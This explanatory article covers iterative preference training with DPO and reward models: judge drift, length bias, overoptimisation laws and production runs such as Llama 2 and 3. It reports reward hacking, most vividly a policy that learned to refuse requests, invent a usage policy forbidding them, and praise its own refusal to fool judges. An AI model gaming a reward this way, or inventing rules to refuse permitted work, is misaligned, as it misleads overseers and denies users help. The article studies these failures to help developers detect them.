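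They tried to correct for this by giving more weight to comparisons the current policy was likely to produce, then refitting the judge without any new labels. They used PPO, with a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. On summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the win rate rose from 62.9 per cent with ordinary PPO to 73.6 per cent with two refits. But the judge may account for only part of that gain. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO reached 59.6 per cent. Moving the reference of the KL penalty to the latest policy raised this to 67.5 per cent with the original judge, and refitting the judge as well raised it to 71.7 per cent. The weights also varied very little. A pair that had become 3.3 million times more likely counted only about 1.5 per cent more, so it is unclear why the refitted judge did better.

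A judge can be accurate on a public test set and still mislabel the current policy's responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback responses but low accuracy on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving. To check for this, a developer can have people or a stronger judge label about 200 pairs from the current policy each round and compare those labels with the judge's. At an accuracy near 75 per cent, the standard error with 200 pairs is 3 points, so a fall of 10 points between rounds would be noticeable.

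### Why the same judge labels worse as responses become alike

A judge can also lose accuracy without going stale. Suppose that the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and that the judge's score equals true quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation ν. On average, the share of a score difference that reflects real quality is:

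$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\nu^2}$$

With ν fixed at 0.5, this share falls quickly as the responses become more alike. The table also shows the chance of labelling a pair correctly when the pair is two random responses and when it is the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Share of score difference that is real | Random pair labelled correctly | Best and worst of eight labelled correctly | Score gap, best to worst of eight | Real gap |
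|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 85% | Over 99% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | About 96% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 65% | About 83% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Between the first row and the last, the score gap halves but the real gap shrinks to an eighth of its size. A developer who watched only the judge's scores would greatly underestimate how much the pairs had got worse. The DPO loss uses only the label, so a pair with a real gap of 0.3 starts a round with the same weight as one with a gap of 2.5. A mislabelled pair also starts with that weight.

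Choosing the best and worst of several responses still gives more accurate labels than choosing two at random, as long as the judge's errors are random. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If one response in 100 contains something that the judge greatly overrates, a sample of five includes one 5 per cent of the time, but a sample of 200 includes one 87 per cent of the time. With 200 samples, such a response would become the chosen one for most prompts.

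Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and trained four Llama-3 and Mistral policies on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Performance did not improve steadily with more samples, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct it declined. The policies did better when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean instead of at the minimum. With the best such pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points above the usual method.

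Judge error doesn't fully explain this result. When Xiao and colleagues took the best of more and more samples but the worst of only five, performance improved up to a point. If overrated responses were the main problem, choosing the highest-scoring of 200 should have done harm. They suspect overfitting, because pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* also reports several cases in which DPO did better with random pairs than with the best and worst of six. Drawing the rejected response from a small sample is an easy precaution whether the cause is judge error or overfitting.

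### Length and style

Length bias is the best-documented example of a judge's bias growing over rounds. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, with a 34-billion-parameter reward model as judge. With ordinary DPO, responses averaged about 5,600 characters by the third round, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and contained meaningless repetition. The paper's results table lists a raw win rate of 57.6 per cent at that point and a length-controlled rate of 45.5 per cent. The text gives the length-controlled rate as 12 per cent, but that figure is probably the gap between the two rates.

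Their method, iLR-DPO, adds the difference in length, measured in tokens, to the margin inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big)$$

With α = 0.02, a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2 to the margin. This lowers the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.12, as if the policy had already learned most of the preference. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the judge preferred the shorter response.

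The first round had no length penalty because responses were still short, but the next two did. The length-controlled win rate rose from 17.7 per cent at the start to 29.4, 42.1 and 50.5 per cent after the three rounds, while the average length stayed near 2,000 characters after the first round. The final score is 5 points above that of unpenalised training, a difference barely outside the noise. The penalty did not prevent losses in other abilities. GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7 per cent after the first round to 65.8 per cent after the third, a drop of more than four standard errors.

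Later results with length penalties are less encouraging. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds on a Mistral-7B policy, with PairRM as judge. Responses averaged 1,409 characters after an initial round of offline DPO and 1,709 at the end. Subtracting a length penalty from the judge's score reduced the final average only to 1,689, and a penalty in the loss reduced it to 1,613. Responses had grown much less than in the iLR-DPO experiment, so the penalties had less to correct.

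Kim and colleagues found that responses changed in more than length. When GPT-4o named the most prominent feature of each response, such as clarity or vividness, the mix of features moved further from its starting point over the rounds. The policy's implicit reward also became less accurate at ranking pairs by honesty and harmlessness. That is a warning sign, but ranking accuracy poorly predicts what a policy writes.

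Removing one bias can leave others intact. *BA-DPO* (2026), which models each annotator's bias towards an attribute the developer names, found that correcting for length left a bias towards a second attribute. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined datasets in which one model wrote the chosen responses and another the rejected ones. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the two were easy to tell apart by length. Even without length, a simple classifier could separate some pairs by formatting such as bold text and heading marks. The paper did not remove these features during training, so it does not establish that they caused the poor results.

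The source of the labels can affect how long the trained model's responses are, even when the responses being labelled are the same. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with a rule that always prefers the larger model's response. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced responses about 200 characters longer.

A developer can measure such biases directly by comparing the judge's preferences with people's on the same pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and defines length bias as how much more often the judge prefers the longer response than people do. This avoids penalising a judge for preferring long answers that really are better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead edits a response to add only the suspect feature, such as by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The developer can then correct the bias by adding the edited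 responses to the judge's training data as rejected ones.

### Whether a stronger judge is enough

A judge that reasons before scoring can prevent some reward hacking, but the policy can learn to exploit it too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it, some scoring immediately and others reasoning first. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree. But policies trained with GRPO against the judges that scored immediately kept gaining training reward while their scores from the gold judge began to fall. Both scores rose for policies trained against the judges that reasoned first.

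The high gold scores were misleading. A Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the evaluator for the benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons. Using a different model as evaluator does not guarantee that a rising score reflects better responses, so someone still has to read a sample of them.

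Averaging the scores of several judges can reduce errors that the judges do not share. If five judges have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging reduces it to 0.22. For responses whose true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.25, the average share of a score difference that reflects true quality then rises from 20 to 56 per cent. But judges trained on the same data share many errors, and averaging does not remove those.

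*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five small reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses by the average score still led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest of the five scores, or penalising disagreement among them, prevented it. With PPO, these two rules also needed a small KL penalty. The paper did not test DPO, but a developer could use either rule to choose pairs.

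### A separate judge or the policy's implicit reward

The judge can matter even when it has seen no more data than the policy. Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to find out why iterative DPO does better than offline DPO. They took about 4,700 training prompts from a dataset of human conversations with a chatbot and relabelled the response pairs with a gold reward model based on Mistral-7B. For offline DPO, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on these pairs. For iterative DPO, they first trained a separate judge on the same pairs, starting from the same Pythia checkpoint but with an output layer that gives a single score. They then trained the policy for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight new responses per prompt.

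The separate judge was more accurate than a DPO policy's implicit reward at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses, at every number of responses tested. In a repeat of the iterative run, the policy's implicit reward labelled the responses in place of the judge. The table gives win rates according to the gold reward model, averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen responses.

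| Responses | No separate judge | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 63.3% (offline DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| New each round | 66.8% | 72.7% |

Iterative DPO with a separate judge beat offline DPO by 9.4 points, and replacing the judge with the implicit reward cut that lead by 5.9 points. DP3O provides a second estimate of the judge's contribution. It trains on the original responses but adds the judge's estimated probabilities to the labels, so a pair can count as 70 per cent in favour of one response. DP3O beat offline DPO by 4.7 points. By either estimate, the separate judge accounts for at least half of the 9.4-point lead, and new responses account for much of the rest. Using the judge's probabilities in the iterative run as well raised the win rate to 74.3 per cent.

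Since the judge was trained on the same pairs, its advantage must come from how it generalises. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones, a DPO policy memorised them almost perfectly, while the separate judge did little better than chance. They attribute this to the judge's much simpler output layer. Because the judge cannot easily fit random labels, it is also less likely to learn the mistakes in real ones.

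The experiment also shows that a poor judge can make the policy worse with each round. With 45 per cent of the original labels flipped, the iterative policy beat the starting model on 24 per cent of prompts after the first round, 19 per cent after the second and 17 per cent after the third. Offline DPO on the same noisy pairs still won on 52 per cent. Purely random labels should have left the policy near 50 per cent, so this judge probably had a consistent preference for worse responses, which each round reinforced. With 30 per cent flipped, the iterative policy still did better than the offline one.

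These results come from small, old models and a gold reward that follows the Bradley-Terry model, as the judge does. In a further test where a language model supplied the true preferences, the separate judge was still right on 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 68 per cent for a language model trained to compare responses and 52 per cent for one that was only prompted. Those two judges used a different 2-billion-parameter model, so the comparison does not show that reward models are better in general.

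The result is compatible with the explanation based on drift, because timing and label quality can both matter. Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from an online run without changing their labels, and most of the run's advantage disappeared. A separate preference model had labelled every pair, so the judge can't have been the whole explanation there. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the schedule and changed the labels. In a longer run, drift should also reduce the separate judge's advantage as the policy moves away from the original pairs, but three rounds were too few to show whether it does.

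### When the policy judges its own responses

Self-judging can work, as Yuan and colleagues showed by improving a policy over two rounds with its own judgements as labels. Its weakness is that the same parameters produce both the responses and the labels. If the policy has wrongly learned to associate a confident tone with quality, it tends both to write confident answers and to prefer them. Training on those labels strengthens the error, which then carries into the next round. A fixed judge may also favour confident answers, but that preference does not grow from round to round.

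In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, responses after four rounds averaged 2,412 characters when the policy's implicit reward was the judge and 1,709 when PairRM was the judge. The two runs also used different values of β, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tested an extreme case in which the label always favoured the latest policy. The first round gave a Qwen3-4B policy a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later round, the previous round's policy wrote the chosen responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones. When training continued from the latest policy, the trait usually persisted or grew stronger, and in some runs it became extreme. Responses mostly remained coherent, but in one mystical example the sentences had become very short by the fourth round. When each round restarted from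 the original model, the trait mostly stopped growing.

A judge's own responses may really be better, so a developer can't tell from their win rate alone whether the judge favours them. *PRIMEAPE* isolates the preference specific to a judge by measuring how much more often it prefers a related model's responses than people do, then subtracting the same excess for six unrelated judges.

Some remedies try to make a policy's internal judgements more consistent. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes several, including a method by Wang and colleagues (2025) that encourages the implicit rewards from different rounds to agree. The benefit depends on how much the judgements' errors overlap. Suppose two judgements are each right 70 per cent of the time and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49 per cent of pairs and both wrong on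 9 per cent, so 84 per cent of the remaining labels are correct. If they always make the same errors, the filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

### What the theory of self-rewarding training proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a preprint from February 2026, proves that repeated self-rewarding can make a policy more confident. Putting its reward, the log-probability of a response under the current policy, into the closed-form solution gives:

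$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round makes probable responses more probable. If a policy gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, then with β = 1 the wrong answer's share rises to 69 per cent after one ideal round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. The right answer's share would rise in the same way if it were the more common one, so whether the process helps depends on which answer the policy already gives more often.

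The main theorem limits how often the final policy gives its own most probable response a probability of 1 − δ or less. With n pairs per round and T rounds, the limit is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-\frac{T-1}{2}}\right]$$

Here κ₀ is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the starting policy's probability for its most probable response. κ₀ is large when the starting policy tends to give even its most probable response a low probability. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which the paper links to large early gains followed by a plateau.

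The assumptions make that explanation weaker than it looks. The constant c is the lowest probability that the policy gives its top response on any prompt in any round, including the start, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the next most likely one. By definition, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the second term cannot exceed the first, and running more rounds can at most halve the limit. The limit is also too loose to be useful for long responses. If a policy gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 0.0000002. Even with γ and δ set to 1, the first term alone then keeps the limit above 1 until each round has nearly 5 million pairs.

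The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, and it replaces the logistic DPO loss with a squared error. It does not refer to correct answers or human preferences, so a policy that comes to put nearly all its probability on its own wrong answers satisfies the guarantee.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and some other fields, a program can judge responses by comparing their final answers with known ones. This judge does not become less reliable as the policy changes, because an answer's correctness does not depend on which policy wrote it, and it does not favour long responses. But it labels a whole response by its final answer, so a chosen response can contain faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

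How often a lucky guess produces a preference pair depends on how easy the answer is to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses at random gets at least one of eight attempts right 90 per cent of the time. Almost every question it cannot solve will therefore produce a preference pair in which neither response reasons better than the other. The ARC questions Pang and colleagues used are multiple choice, whereas GSM8K asks for a number, which is much harder to guess.

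As a policy improves, a smaller share of its correct answers are lucky guesses, so improvement makes these labels more reliable, the opposite of its effect with a noisy reward model. If a policy can solve 20 per cent of such questions and guesses the rest, half of its correct answers are lucky. If it can solve 80 per cent, only 6 per cent are. But questions that the policy always answers correctly produce no pairs, so later rounds draw more of their data from questions it still guesses on, where lucky answers are common. A developer can reduce the problem by rewriting multiple-choice questions to require a free answer, or by having a second judge check the reasoning of the chosen responses. Formal proofs avoid the problem because Lean checks every step.

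## Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model

A developer who has no answer checker can have people label the current policy's responses in every round and retrain the reward model on those labels. The reward model then learns from responses like the ones it has to judge. Judges also get worse when two responses are nearly alike, and retraining helps less with this because people struggle to choose between such responses too.

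Most of the evidence comes from RLHF with a separate reward model. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out that iterative DPO had been studied far less than offline DPO, and that the companies behind the best-known repeated runs had not fully published their data and training details.

### How several rounds change the overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models with PPO and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, closely following this formula:

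$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Here π₀ is the initial model, so d measures how far training has moved the policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10 and returns to zero near d = 28. Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger d. A KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve.

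Gao and colleagues then used the formula to predict the effect of retraining, without running that experiment. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model on new labels before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)). The final score is:

$$R_k(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

Splitting the distance into k rounds therefore adds b·d·ln k. With the same constants and d = 10:

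| Number of rounds | Final gold score | Added by one more round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 | |
| 2 | 5.17 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 6.39 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 7.92 | 0.67 |

Several rounds do better because each retraining starts a new curve. A single round of length 10 reaches the flat top of the curve, while five rounds of length 2 stay on the steep early part. The formula can't hold for every k, since ln k grows without limit, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when rounds become very short. The formula also leaves out the cost of labels. If every retraining needs as many new labels as the first, the five-round run costs five times as much to label.

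### Why the formula does not predict a plateau

The shrinking numbers in the last column compare five separate runs that all move the policy by the same total distance, so they don't show gains fading from round to round. A developer who adds a round to an existing run usually lets the policy move further. If each round moves the policy by a further distance δ, each adds the same amount, δ(a − b ln δ), which is 1.58 when δ = 2.

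So if rounds of equal length bring smaller and smaller gains, a must have fallen or b must have risen. If the developer measures distance only from the initial model, another possibility is that the distances don't add up. A round that raises this distance from 2 to 4 may have covered more than 2, because the policy can change direction between rounds.

Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data, which new labels can reduce. They link a to ordinary noise in the scores, and note that repeated rounds do not reduce the loss this noise causes. Because noise makes up a larger share of score differences as a policy's responses become more alike, a could fall from round to round even with a freshly trained reward model. If a fell by 0.2 each round, five rounds of length 2 would add 1.58, 1.18, 0.78, 0.38 and −0.02. These numbers are only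 an illustration, since Gao and colleagues did not measure a over several rounds.

### Four rounds with a known gold reward

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such an experiment with much smaller models. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most variants with eight random seeds and one with four.

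Retraining made the reward model much harder to exploit. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 (d ≈ 14) and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial model kept a positive score even at high divergence, though some overoptimisation remained. Each round also raised the gold score a policy could reach at a given divergence, but by less each time, and for most variants the gains diminished after three rounds.

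Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | All labels so far, the latest only, or a sample from all rounds of the same size as one round | Using all labels was best, especially at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 |
| Reward used in training | The latest reward model, the mean or lowest score of all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and lowest scores came close to pooling the labels |
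| Starting policy | The initial model, the latest policy, or a model partway between a round's starting and final policies | The initial model was most reliable and the latest policy worst |

The benefit of pooling seems to come mainly from the number of labels. The sample from all rounds was as varied as the full pool but only as large as a single round, and it did only slightly better than the latest labels alone. By the fourth round, the full pool had 4,000 comparisons, while a single round had 1,000. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons did much better, but making four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one pass.

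The threshold may be different for other models, but the first reward model in the four-round experiment probably had too little data. Some of the later improvement could then have come from any 4,000 labels, including labels on the initial model's responses, but there was no such run for comparison. The experiment is also biased in favour of new labels, because the same model provided them and gave the final scores. Human labels are less reliable. When researchers at Anthropic checked their crowdworkers' choices, the researchers agreed with only about 63 per cent.

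Starting each round from the latest policy failed because the KL penalty was very weak and the early rounds had already overoptimised the policy heavily. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the initial model, with labels sampled the same way, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which left the policy's responses too similar for further training to improve it. Starting partway between the initial model and the latest policy gave steady gains on average, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover. Stopping each round near its peak gold score should reduce this problem.

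Restarting makes the policy more reliable but discards its earlier progress. The policy covers the whole distance again in every round, so the formula for k shorter rounds no longer applies, and any improvement has to come from a better reward model. That improvement can fade simply because each new batch of labels enlarges the pool by a smaller proportion. For DPO, the starting point also raises the question of which reference model to use, which a later section covers.

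### When retraining repeats the error

New labels help only if the reward model can represent the preferences they record. Suppose again that the best answers are about 300 words long, and that the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". From the first labels, on short answers, it learns that longer is better. Once the policy writes answers of 400 to 500 words, the new labels favour shorter ones. A reward model trained only on the new labels pushes the policy below 300 words, to lengths that the first labels had already shown to be too short. Pooling the labels prevents this swing, but the two sets then largely cancel out, and length has little effect on the reward. Only a more flexible model can learn from the same labels that quality peaks at about 300 words.

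*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this feedback more generally. The policy's responses receive a score now and then become training data for the next reward model. Standard methods optimise only the current score, so the policy can move towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses can reinforce the error. In small simulations, this feedback problem was most likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model often helped considerably.

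Their remedy adjusts a response's score according to how the latest retraining changed the reward model's preference for it. If retraining has just lowered that preference, the response is probably still overrated. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B over 500 updates, each time training the policy on the highest-scoring of eight responses. On 817 questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA, the policy trained with this adjustment won 54.6 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. This result was only just statistically significant, and nearly half the comparisons were ties. When the adjustment could use the true preferences directly, the win rate rose to 63.2 per cent.

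That test supports the remedy more than the diagnosis, because it shows that the adjusted policy did better than the ordinary one but not that the ordinary one got worse over time. The researchers also trained only the reward model's final layer. A production reward model can usually adapt much more, so it should be less prone to this failure.

New labels also cannot easily correct a bias that accompanies better responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a policy to show an irrelevant bias mainly in its good responses. Labellers chose the better responses, so the reward model learned to favour the bias along with the quality. Over five rounds with new labels, pooled data and a restart each time, the bias grew almost unchecked at first. Retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth round, and quality then improved more slowly as well.

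### Weekly labels at Anthropic

Anthropic ran this kind of loop on a much larger scale, updating a 52-billion-parameter model roughly weekly for about five weeks (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers talked with the latest policies and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those reward models to train new policies. For helpfulness, they collected 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, 52,000 from a system that picked the highest-scoring of several responses, and 22,000 from the weekly policies.

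In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings and number of comparisons, about 44,000 each, but varied where the comparisons came from. One policy used only comparisons from the initial model, while the other used equal shares from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so labels on better responses helped more than the same number of labels on the initial model's responses. The experiment compared two finished policies, so it doesn't show how much each week contributed.

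The same paper gives reasons to expect smaller gains in later rounds. Its final reward model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74 per cent of the time for the initial model's responses, 70 per cent for the picked ones and 67 per cent for those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues explain that good responses are harder to tell apart, and they expected diminishing returns once policies scored highly enough. The crowdworkers face the same difficulty. To establish which of two kinds of response people prefer, at the usual 95 per cent level, a developer needs about 12 labels if 75 per cent of people agree, 39 if 65 per cent agree and 380 if 55 per cent agree.

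The other reason is that reward-model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every batch is the same size, the second doubles the total while the fifth increases it by a quarter. The fifth batch then adds about a third as much accuracy as the second, even if its labels are just as good.

### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta's developers partly offset this by collecting larger batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches of human comparisons, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. Even so, the second batch quadrupled the total, while the fourteenth increased it by only 21 per cent. Reward-model accuracy was still rising with more data at the end.

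Annotators rated how much better the chosen response was, and the share of pairs they rated "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose sharply over the batches. The helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7 per cent of pairs with a significantly better response, but on only 54.7 per cent of these nearly tied pairs. Its average accuracy could therefore fall just because more of the pairs were nearly tied.

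The developers used these labels to train five successive versions of the chat model. The third version already beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety when scored by the developers' own reward models, which they acknowledge may favour their chat model. The margin was smaller when GPT-4 was the evaluator, but the latest version still won more than 60 per cent of comparisons.

The third version was also worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Up to then, the developers had trained each version only on the highest-scoring responses from the one before. They then added top responses from all earlier versions to the training data, and report, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance. New labels alone do not remove this risk, because a batch with few poems provides little evidence about rhyme.

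For each new batch, they had both the new policy and the previous one write responses, so the annotators' choices also measured whether the latest round had helped. This comparison needs no extra labels, uses prompts that neither policy has trained on, and would suit any loop with human labels.

### Six rounds with DPO

Llama 3 is the most relevant of these production runs because Meta used DPO to train it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with supervised training followed by DPO. Meta collected new human preferences and new supervised data every round, and made the prompts harder as the model improved.

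But they also changed much else:

| Run | Training method | Other changes between rounds or versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | PPO | A changing group of crowdworkers and different training settings; several policies in use at once to keep responses varied |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Supervised training on the best samples, with PPO added after the fourth version | Harder prompts, more annotators, adjusted sampling temperatures, reuse of older samples, and a new method for following an instruction over many turns |
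| Llama 3, 2024 | Supervised training, then DPO | Harder prompts, new supervised data, specialised models for code and for languages other than English, and revised data filters |

These reports therefore can't show how quickly the gains from new labels fade. Even if six rounds of Llama 3 training were productive, six rounds of DPO on similar prompts might not be, because Llama 3's developers also added other training material. For code alone, they generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for supervised training.

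Harder prompts also make progress difficult to measure. In the Llama 2 data, policies received lower reward scores on prompts from later batches, which the developers took as a sign that the prompts had become harder. If developers score each policy only on prompts from its own round, average reward can fall even as the policies improve. Testing every policy on the same set of prompts avoids this.

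Llama 3's training on code also shows the value of outside evidence. The smaller models improved considerably when trained on data from a larger, more capable model. Training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. The developers then ran the generated programs against tests, returned the errors to the model, and kept only solutions that passed every check. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. This was supervised training, but a DPO loop faces the same limit when its labels contain only what the policy has already learned.

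### What carries over to DPO

A developer can run DPO directly on new human-labelled pairs, without a reward model. This avoids the risk that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, but each label covers only one pair. A reward model can score any number of new responses, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this helps even when the reward model is trained on the same pairs as the policy.

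The advice to pool labels applies to the reward model, but not necessarily to the DPO pairs. A comparison of two old responses still contains information about what people prefer, so it can help a reward model. The same pair may be of little use for training the policy, as Tang and colleagues found when they shuffled the pairs from an online run. The Llama 3 developers trained the reward model on all the preference data but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. Llama 2's loss of rhyming ability is a reason to keep some older material, but the fix in that case involved supervised training on good responses and may not work the same way with DPO pairs.

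The scaling law transfers less readily to repeated DPO. Gao and colleagues fitted it to PPO runs, almost all without a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall within a single epoch of DPO, but their result does not establish that distances add up over several rounds or that a and b stay constant. The formula is therefore not a reliable basis for forecasting the gain from a fifth round.

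Retraining the reward model without new labels is cheaper and can be tried first. Ackermann and colleagues improved a PPO policy by reweighting the old comparisons and refitting the reward model, so new labels may not be the cause of a gain after retraining. If a language model provides the new labels, the retrained reward model can imitate its judgements more accurately on the latest responses, but also learns its biases.

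A small test can show whether more labelling is likely to help. The Llama 2 developers set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test their reward models. A developer can do the same with a batch from the latest policy, retrain the reward model on the rest, and compare the old and retrained models on the comparisons set aside. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy of 65 per cent, the standard error of each model's accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points. If the retrained model is clearly more accurate, the old one was out of date and the new labels are helping. If both are right on only 55 per cent of pairs, the responses are probably too alike or the labels too noisy, and another batch of the same kind will probably add little.

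## Keeping the pairs informative as the model improves

A round can fail even when its responses are fresh and its labels are correct. DPO learns only from the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and that difference tends to shrink as the policy improves. On a mathematics problem, the policy may get every sampled answer right, which leaves no wrong answer to use as the rejected response. On a chat prompt, its best and worst answers may differ only in wording.

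### How many prompts still give a pair

Suppose that the policy solves a problem with probability p and writes N independent solutions. All N are right with probability p^N, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. A preference pair needs at least one right and one wrong solution, so the chance of getting one is:

$$P(\text{pair}) = 1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance of a pair from 8 samples | Chance of a pair from 64 samples |
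|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.8 | 83% | Over 99% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 6% |

Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the chance of getting a pair, so a problem that the policy solves 1 per cent of the time is as unlikely to give one as a problem it solves 99 per cent of the time. When p is close to 1, the chance is roughly N(1 − p), so halving the failure rate roughly halves the number of pairs. Drawing 64 samples instead of 8 recovers many of the lost pairs but takes eight times as much compute, and the policy can gain at most one percentage point on a problem it already solves 99 per cent of the time.

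A theorem in *MMR1* (2025), which trains models on images and text with reinforcement learning, is consistent with this. Under smoothness conditions, the expected improvement from one update has a lower bound proportional to the variance of the prompt's reward. For right-or-wrong answers, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound, it doesn't prove that low-variance prompts yield little improvement.

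### How success uses up a fixed set of prompts

Take 1,000 problems. At the start, the policy solves 400 of them 90 per cent of the time, another 400 half the time, and the last 200 never. Suppose that each round halves the failure rate on the first 800, and that the developer samples eight solutions per problem:

| Round | Accuracy before the round | Problems that give a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 625 |
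| 2 | 68.0% | 495 |
| 3 | 74.0% | 336 |
| 4 | 77.0% | 200 |
| 5 | 78.5% | 109 |

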